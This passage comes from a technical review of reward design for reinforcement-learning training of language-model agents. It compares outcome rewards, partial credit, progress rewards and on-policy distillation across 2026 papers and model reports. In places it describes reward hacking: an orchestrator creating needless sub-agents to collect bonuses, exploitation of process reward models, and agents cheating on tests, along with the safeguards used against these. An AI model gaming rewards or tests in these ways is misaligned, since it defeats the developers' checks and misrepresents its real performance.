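Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with two larger Qwen3 models in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. Their baseline rewarded an agent only when its patch passed the tests. In the other version, the policy also compared pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task and judged which had made more progress, for example by searching the right part of the code. The resulting ranking raised or lowered a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt could never receive a higher reward than a successful one.

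| Model | Training steps | Tests only | Tests plus ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% |

These success rates are for SWE-bench Verified. Random extra rewards of the same size left the 14-billion-parameter model at 30.9%, so the content of the ranking seems to have mattered. The improvement did not shrink between 270 and 400 steps, but it was half as large in the bigger model. Both observations are uncertain, because the gains are only slightly larger than the variation between test runs, and the reported standard deviations don't cover variation between training runs. The judge also saw a correct patch for each training task, so the extra reward drew on a known solution as well as the policy's own judgement.

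Partial credit made a clearer difference in a task with a long input but few decisions. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. The training examples averaged 49,000 tokens. One reward gave credit for the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, and the other required a perfect order. A random arrangement of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place and scores 0.125 under the partial-credit reward.

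With Llama 3.1 8B, the two rewards led to similar scores on a test of long-document skills. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the all-or-nothing reward led to much worse scores, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that training was unstable because positive rewards were scarce. This result concerns sparse rewards more than long horizons, since the model gives a single answer. The two models are similar in size but responded differently to the same change, so it is risky to generalise from one model.

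### Rewarding progress toward a known solution

Fu and colleagues tested a reward that arrives during an attempt, whereas the denser rewards described so far all arrive at the end. Their method, progressive point matching, divides a reference solution to each task into intermediate results, which they call reasoning points. For a mathematics problem, these might be four lemmas followed by the answer. The policy does not see the reference solution. After each segment of an attempt, a judge counts how many points the attempt has reached so far, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. If an attempt with four segments reaches one lemma in the first, another in the third and no other points, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

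A simple count would discourage original solutions. An attempt that found the answer by a different route might match only the final point and earn 1, while one that proved two lemmas and got stuck would earn 2. Fu and colleagues therefore record which points depend on which. A point counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, a rule they call shortcutting. Every point leads to the answer, so an attempt that reaches it by any route earns all five.

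The more points there are, the more closely the policy has to follow the reference. The method would come close to imitation if every token were a point, and it would be an outcome reward if the answer were the only point.

The team first used two tasks in which a program can check every step. In one, the policy solves a series of independent arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applies a series of operations to a matrix, each depending on the result of the one before. Outcome-only training fell further behind as either series got longer, and the gap grew faster with the independent puzzles, as the signal-to-noise theorem predicts.

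A more natural test used GSM-Infinite, which generates math word problems that require a chosen number of operations. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of three problem lengths. They divided each attempt into four segments and used a Gemini model as the judge. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens. All the denser rewards also included the outcome reward.

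| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, as one score at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |
| Logical correctness, by segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

On the short problems, outcome rewards worked about as well as rewards for each segment, and a single partial-credit score at the end did best. At 16 operations, outcome-only training hardly improved the model, while segment rewards raised its success rate sevenfold. At 24 operations, even partial credit stopped helping. The advantage of segment rewards over outcome rewards fell from 33 points to 10 between the last two lengths, because the longest problems were hard for every method with this amount of training.

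The last row shows that more frequent feedback can hurt performance. Rewarding segments for being logically sound produced lower success rates than the outcome reward at all three lengths. A segment can be correct without bringing the solution closer, much like the empty steps used to exploit process reward models.

Two further runs at 24 operations weaken the case that progress rewards alone made the difference. Without the added outcome reward, the success rate was 6.3%, hardly better than before training. The method also omits GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, and restoring it cut the success rate from 19.1% to 7.1%, below the 9.1% of outcome-only training. Fu and colleagues reported no outcome-only run without the division, so part of the method's lead may come from omitting it.

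### Problems on which outcome rewards never start

Fu and colleagues also collected 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. They trained a model of that size on these problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt, then tested it on the same problems with a limit of about 16,000.

| Training | Success rate | At least one success in eight attempts |
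|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward, with the start of the solution shown on half the prompts | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Progress by segment, without shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Progress by segment | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Outcome-only training changed nothing, because only about 0.2% of attempts gave the algorithm anything to learn from, compared with about 95% with progress rewards. Progress rewards improved the model modestly, but it still fails on more than 96% of its attempts. Shortcutting did not help consistently. When the team allowed 8,000 tokens in training, the model reached 3.9% with shortcutting and 4.1% without it.

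The advantage almost disappeared on problems that the model could sometimes solve. A similar model began with a 15.6% success rate on a second set of problems. After training, Fu and colleagues tested it on problems it had not practised. Progress rewards led by 45.9% to 44.1% on problems from the same source and by 37.9% to 35.4% on a 2025 university-run competition. The outcome reward led by 56.0% to 53.5% on the 2025 AIME.

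In all the mathematics experiments, the method needed a solution to each problem beforehand. For the word problems, the program that generated them also supplied the solutions and their intermediate results, and a Gemini model judged the attempts. For the two sets of harder problems, Gemini models wrote the reference solutions and divided them into points. On those problems, a stronger model's knowledge replaced the designers' beliefs about useful steps, which places the method closer to learning from a teacher than to hand-written shaping. Copying the same kind of solutions directly was much less successful and lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 51.0% to 9.8%, perhaps because the solutions left out the longer reasoning that the model relies on. Reference solutions are easy to obtain when a better model exists, but not for tasks that no person or model has completed.

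### How the results fit together

The next table shows the main comparisons. For each task, it lists the best result from either partial credit or progress rewards.

| Task | Success before reinforcement learning | Rollouts per task | Outcome reward | Denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, 1.5B model | 6.9% | 8 | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Travel planning, 7B model | 19.7% | 8 | 60.9% | 62.8% |
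| AppWorld | 22.8% | 32 | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| Word problems, 8 operations | 13.4% | 16 | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Word problems, 16 operations | 5.6% | 16 | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Word problems, 24 operations | 5.6% | 16 | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Hardest mathematics problems | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The choice of reward hardly mattered when the model already succeeded about a fifth of the time, but only the denser reward produced any improvement when it almost never succeeded. Pu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues can both be right because they worked at different ends of this range. The travel results fit Pu and colleagues' claim that outcome rewards can be enough, although Wu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from those results.

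The starting success rate doesn't fully explain the results, however. The small travel model began at 6.9% and the word-problem model at 5.6%, but the word-problem model had twice as many rollouts per task. If all tasks were equally hard, about 60% of its rollout groups would have contained a success, compared with 44% for the travel model. Yet outcome-only training raised the travel model's success rate fivefold and barely changed the word-problem model's.

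The mixture of tasks is one likely reason. The travel model was trained on easy requests alongside hard ones and could transfer what it learned, whereas every word problem in a run had the same length. The collapse after training on hard travel requests alone also supports this explanation.

Lucky guesses may be another reason. The model solved 13.4% of the 8-operation problems. If its chance of success fell at a constant rate with each operation, it would have solved 1.8% of the 16-operation problems and 0.2% of the 24-operation problems, but it solved 5.6% of each. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, and rewarding a guess teaches the model nothing about the calculation.

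Starting with shorter problems might therefore be an easier alternative to progress rewards. Outcome-only training brought the model to 68.4% at 8 operations. If that skill carried over, the same arithmetic gives about 47% at 16, which is more than enough for outcome rewards to work. Fu and colleagues didn't test this because they trained on each length separately.

Researchers still disagree about what to do when successes are rare. Pu and colleagues would add rollouts, which looks practical for the word problems. At a 5.6% success rate, 32 rollouts would raise the share of groups with at least one success to about 84%. For the hardest mathematics problems, reaching 80% would take about 400 rollouts per problem, and that estimate relies on successes that occurred only when the model could write 8,000 tokens or more. At the 4,000-token limit, the model had no successes before training. Extra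 attempts can't replace progress rewards there, although easier problems or a stronger starting model might.

The teams also trained their models differently, which limits any comparison between their results. Wu and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and removing that penalty lowered CANOPY's score by 7 points. The omission may have mattered less for travel planning, where the model trained on each request five times instead of 90. Nobody knows whether the gap of 1 to 3 points between success-only training and the best travel reward would remain with CANOPY's settings.

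Evidence that denser rewards become more valuable as tasks get longer comes only from the puzzles and word problems. AppWorld attempts averaged 42.5 turns in training, but an agent that sees an error message can often correct its code, so it doesn't have to get every turn right. None of the three teams lengthened a realistic agent task while keeping the model, the rollouts and the mix of difficulties the same.

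## What recent model reports disclose about rewards for agents

The controlled comparisons on long agent tasks used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies train much larger agents and describe parts of their methods in technical reports. Four reports from 2026 give useful detail about rewards. Moonshot AI published *Kimi K2.5* (2026) in February, and DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) in June. The Chinese video company Kuaishou published the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) in July, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) in August. Kimi K2.5 and the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 each have more than a trillion parameters.

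All four developers used outcome rewards, but none relied on them alone. In the table, a hand-written term counts as kept if the developer did not describe annealing it.

| Report | Outcome reward | Shaping annealed to zero | Hand-written terms kept | Dense signals that are not rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Rules check verifiable tasks; models grade the rest | Bonuses for starting sub-agents and for their finishing | Token budget | Demonstrations |
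| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests check verifiable tasks; a model grades the rest | None | Length penalties | Demonstrations; more than ten teachers |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | All tests passed | None | Penalties for bad habits; credit for progress in failed attempts | Demonstrations; a critic; five teachers |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | One score for the whole attempt | None | Less credit for faulty steps and long answers in successful attempts | Demonstrations; two teachers |

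The reward terms that developers kept serve different purposes. A length penalty expresses part of the goal, since users want quick and cheap answers. A bonus for opening the right file rewards a step that developers guess will lead to success.

### Kimi K2.5's bonuses for parallel work

Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, a model that splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and combines their results. For the trip request, one sub-agent could look up trains while another searched for hotels that accept dogs. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator received their answers much as it would search results. This simplified credit assignment because Moonshot didn't have to judge each sub-agent's work by the final outcome. The outcome is a bad guide to that work, since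 a trip can succeed even if one sub-agent did poorly and fail even if most did well.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The r_perf term scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of sub-agents that complete their assigned work.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that is new to delegation will probably split tasks badly and do worse than it would alone. An outcome reward could then teach it to stop delegating before it learns to split tasks well, much as an untrained StarCraft agent could learn to avoid aircraft after early failures with them.

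An orchestrator can collect the bonus for creating sub-agents by creating many of them without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The r_finish term reduces the incentive to do this by rewarding completed subtasks.

Even with both terms, a permanent bonus would encourage reward hacking, because a useless subtask can be easy to complete. Suppose success earns 1 and each of the two bonuses adds at most 0.2. One policy works alone and succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Another delegates trivial subtasks, which distract it from the task, and succeeds only 60% of the time. It collects both bonuses in full and averages 1.0, so training would favour the worse policy.

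Moonshot therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. In the example, working alone becomes the better policy once the two bonuses total less than 0.2. Annealing removes the incentive to delegate needless subtasks, but the behavior may persist because the orchestrator still has to try working alone before training can reinforce that now higher-reward option.

Moonshot went further than OpenAI Five's designers, who annealed the sharing of rewards between heroes but kept the event rewards. Controlled evidence for this kind of annealing is mixed. On TravelPlanner, Wu and colleagues found that shifting from dense to sparse rewards during training gave the best results for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest.

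Two other parts of Kimi K2.5's training favoured parallel work without paying a bonus for it. One was a limit on critical steps, which Moonshot counts as follows:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step and its four sub-agents take 8, 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Dividing the longest job equally between two sub-agents lowers the count to 16, but adding ten idle sub-agents doesn't lower it.

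The other was the choice of tasks. Moonshot created requests that involve many independent sources or several lines of reasoning, which a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits. The requests did not tell the orchestrator to delegate. By the end of training, the designers were therefore encouraging parallel work through the step limit and the tasks, and no longer through the reward, so an agent benefited from delegating only if it helped get the work done.

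On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering information from many sources, the team of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for a single agent. The team also finished such tasks up to 4.5 times as fast. These results measure the benefit of parallel work, not of the two bonuses. In describing the reward, Moonshot doesn't compare its run with one that left the bonuses out or kept them to the end.

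### Token budgets and model-graded work

*Kimi K2.5* describes a rule-based outcome reward and a token budget for reasoning and other agent tasks with checkable results. Kimi k1.5's reward had also favoured short answers, but Moonshot found that models trained under a rigid budget often used extra tokens poorly when given them later. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer that exceeds the budget earns nothing if the model already solves that problem often enough. In the other, length doesn't affect the reward.

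Suppose the threshold is 50% and six of eight attempts at a problem are correct. A correct answer that exceeds the budget earns 0 in the first phase and 1 in the second. If only two of the eight attempts were correct, the same answer would earn 1 in both phases. When Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, outputs became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss in performance.

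The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* uses a similar condition. When enough attempts at a problem succeed, short successes receive more credit than long ones, while failed attempts receive no penalty for length. In a comparison on a 35-billion-parameter version of the model, this made answers much shorter and left the training reward about the same. Both methods apply length pressure only after the model has become good at a problem, the reverse of Moonshot's annealed bonuses. The pressure is meant to reduce the cost of running a capable model rather than to help a weak one learn.

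Some work, such as the design of a web page or the level of detail in a report, has no answer key. Moonshot has language models grade such work against rubrics (written lists of criteria) and varies the rubrics to make them harder to exploit. It also adds these grades to the checked results of coding and search agents.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself grades attempts, and DeepSeek trains its grading with reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. But a model that misses an unsupported claim when writing a report may also miss it when grading one.

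### Less credit for faulty steps in successful attempts

Agent training for *Intern-S2-Preview* starts with one outcome reward for each complete attempt. Alone, this reward would reinforce every mistake in a successful attempt, as Karpathy complained.

A separate checker therefore marks messages that contain clear errors, such as an invalid tool name, a malformed argument or a repeated call. Each marked message receives a weight w between −1 and 1, and its advantage, A, changes as follows:

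- If A is positive, the message receives w × A.
- If A is zero or negative, the message receives A unchanged.

If two of the eight attempts in a group succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7. A sound message in a successful attempt receives 1.7. A marked message with w = 0 receives 0, and one with w = −0.5 receives about −0.87, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Every message in a failed attempt receives about −0.6.

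If the weights were applied to failed attempts, training would encourage invalid tool calls, because with w = −0.5 an invalid call in a failed attempt would receive +0.3.

This method gives no bonuses for individual steps, so an agent can't raise the reward for a failed attempt by including tidy steps, as it can under the hand-written reward for valid tool calls in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*. However, this method corrects only one kind of credit error, because a good step in a failed attempt still receives the full penalty.

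The rules can also discourage useful behaviour. An agent might learn something from a failed tool call and use it to finish the task, yet the call could lose its credit. In CANOPY, Pu and colleagues instead weight all the agent's tokens equally. The Shanghai laboratory published reward curves from 160 steps of training with its complete method, but no matching curves without the process weights, so these results can't show which choice is better.

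### KAT-Coder's rules for repairing software

Kuaishou's reward for KAT-Coder-V2.5 is the most heavily shaped of the four. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* divides its rules into three tiers:

- The core score has the most weight. An attempt earns it only by passing every test, including tests that expose the bug and tests that protect existing behaviour.
- Penalties for bad habits apply whether or not the attempt succeeds. They cover repeated text, garbled characters, malformed or misplaced tool calls, and temporary files that the agent leaves behind.
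- Failed attempts can earn credit for finding relevant files and for passing some of the tests.

The file-finding credit uses an F₂ score, which combines precision (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant files that the agent retrieves) and gives recall more weight:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Suppose two files are relevant. An agent that opens ten files, including both relevant ones, scores 0.56, the same as an agent that opens just one file, a relevant one. The formula thus reflects a judgement about how much unnecessary searching is acceptable to find one more relevant file.

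Because failed attempts keep their credit, the theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same here. The high weight on the core score makes it less likely, but still possible, that reliable partial credit will yield more reward than attempting a full repair.

Kuaishou also trained a model to judge the whole attempt against a hand-written rubric based on failures its staff had examined. The judge checks for problems such as changing code without trying to reproduce the bug, or skipping relevant tests after a fix. Its training reward is the share of human-identified problems it finds, minus a penalty for each false alarm.

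A critic supplies a further dense signal by estimating the value of each step. The policy receives only the work so far, but the critic may also receive later turns and the final test results, which help it make these estimates. If the critic only copies the final reward, however, its estimate will be the same at every step, and training will lose the differences between steps that it needs. Kuaishou's description of the critic doesn't explain how training avoids this.

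Kuaishou reports that its full reward system raised the success rate on code repairs and reduced token use, but it published no runs that removed one tier at a time. The partial credit for passing some of the tests is the most doubtful part, because Pu and colleagues found no benefit from a similar reward on AppWorld, though they used a different algorithm and 32 attempts per task.

### Protecting the outcome reward

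Kuaishou first blamed its learning algorithm when rewards rose slowly or training collapsed. An audit then found that the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agent works, had caused at least one failure in about 16% of attempts. Incorrect settings, one of several faults, had corrupted the test results of 6% to 7% of attempts, in effect reversing their rewards. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Pu and colleagues had a similar experience when they stabilised their servers.

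Reward errors do the most damage when success is rare. Suppose 7% of rewards are reversed at random. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 7% of rewarded attempts are failures. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about 88% are failures, and training mostly reinforces failed attempts. Some of the difficulty that researchers attribute to sparse rewards on hard tasks may therefore come from inaccurate rewards.

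Agents can also cheat on the tests. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports hiding the correct patches and the scoring tests, reducing the project's history to one version so that the agent can't look up the eventual fix, and restoring the original test files after the agent stops. It also reports recording server faults separately from genuine failures. These measures required considerable engineering knowledge, but they don't tell the agent how to solve the task.

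### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

For its previous model, DeepSeek had used a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks from different fields. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, which works as follows:

1. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each one learns from demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning with GRPO, using rewards suited to its field.
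2. A single student model writes its own attempt at a task.
3. The specialist in that field reads the attempt and calculates, at every token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward those of the specialist.

More than ten specialists taught the final model. At each position, the training loss measures the gap between the two models with a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

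gap = Σ student probability × log(student probability / specialist probability)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after an error message the student gives the word "edit" a probability of 60% and "test" 40%, while the specialist gives them 10% and 90%. The gap is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Training reduces this gap by making the student more likely to choose "test". The correction applies at the exact point where the student was about to go wrong, even if the attempt later succeeds.

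A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, the signal would be −1.79 if the student wrote "edit" and +0.81 if it wrote "test". Over many attempts the signal averages −0.75, but any single attempt gives a noisy estimate. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it used the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

*Intern-S2-Preview* reports that the version that doesn't send full sets of probabilities between computers was sufficient. Attempts could run to 256,000 tokens, so sending the full sets would have meant transferring a lot of data. The teachers and student also came from the same starting model and were more alike.

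On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token without a shaped reward, because nobody has to decide which events deserve points. The student gains nothing by running the same search ten times unless the specialist would also have repeated it. Much of the specialist's knowledge came from its own reinforcement learning, so outcome rewards still influence the student indirectly, as do any hand-written terms in the specialist's reward. If a poorly chosen bonus gave the specialist a bad habit, the student would learn it too.

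DeepSeek's specialists had to learn their skills before distillation could combine those skills in one model. DeepSeek says that this avoids the loss of performance that often occurs when reinforcement learning mixes many fields. The change doesn't show that dense feedback is better than outcome rewards for learning a new task, because a developer without a capable specialist would still have to find the first successes.

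Long attempts can also make a specialist teacher's advice unreliable, because the student's mistakes can lead to situations the teacher would rarely reach. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's finished answers avoided this problem in training, but they got no practice recovering from their own mistakes.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a way to limit the harm from unreliable specialist feedback. At each position, Kuaishou compares the student's most likely tokens with the specialist's. If the two lists have little in common, that position counts for less in training, and if they differ for long enough, training ignores the rest of the attempt. A specialist's feedback is therefore most likely to fail late in a long attempt, whereas outcome rewards give the least information about the early steps.

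Kuaishou used five specialist teachers. The Shanghai laboratory used only two, one for reasoning and one for agent tasks, after early tests suggested that many narrower specialists would require more resources but bring little benefit. *MLExpert* (2026), a paper on agents for machine-learning engineering, reports that another model, Agents-A1, also combines several specialists in this way.

### Shaping and early rewards in autumn 2026

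Potential-based shaping returned in *Tev* (October 2026), from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles. The team built 1,170 task environments in seven domains, each from a detailed specification that also provides a measure of how much of the task the agent has completed. The training method turns changes in this measure into a reward at every step. *Tev* reports that this makes otherwise intractable tasks trainable, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that progress rewards help most when outcomes provide almost no signal.

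As with KAT-Coder's partial credit, the theorem's guarantee does not hold if failed attempts keep their progress points. The approach also requires tasks where a program can measure progress, so part of the designers' work moves from writing rewards to building environments.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) tested a different way to get feedback sooner. The researchers stopped coding attempts after a fixed number of turns and had a language model judge which were likely to succeed. A stronger model had written the criteria for each task after comparing earlier attempts with their test results, so the early reward also drew on outcomes.

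A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 51.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when trained with early rewards, and 49.7% when trained on complete attempts and their test results. Training with early rewards also used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the earlier attempts used to write the criteria. When two attempts had different outcomes, the early reward was higher for the successful one only about 60% to 65% of the time. Evidently, a rough reward halfway through an attempt can train a model about as well as an accurate one at the end, at least at this model size.

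### What developers leave out

Published recipes show that a combination of methods worked, but rarely which parts were necessary. KAT-Coder-V2.5 solved 65.2% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult software benchmark, and came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models Kuaishou compared. A model trained with a heavily shaped reward can therefore perform well, but this one might have done as well with only the core score. Kuaishou also credits better environments, a more reliable sandbox and distillation.

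Even a paper that includes different rewards may not isolate their effects. *T1* (2026), which trains a 122-billion-parameter model to use a computer terminal, describes one run with a binary reward and another with a dense reward. But the runs used different sets of tasks, and the binary run started from the base model while the dense run started from a model already trained to imitate demonstrations. The paper shows the effects of the training stages more clearly. On a benchmark of long terminal tasks, imitation raised the average score by 4.7 points and reinforcement learning then added 4.3, for a total gain of 9.0.

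Developers also have little reason to describe a bonus that failed, and they may omit the weights that determine how much a bonus mattered. Methods can change quickly as well. Moonshot released *Kimi K3* (2026) in July, less than six months after Kimi K2.5, so the annealed bonuses in K2.5 may not reflect Moonshot's current practice.

Closed laboratories disclose less about how they train teams of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code up to May 4, 2026. The material describes how these products run several agents in parallel, including a project in which sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler, but not whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train that coordination. Zhang found Kimi to be the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator,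 so most of what outsiders know about rewards for coordinating agents comes from one company.
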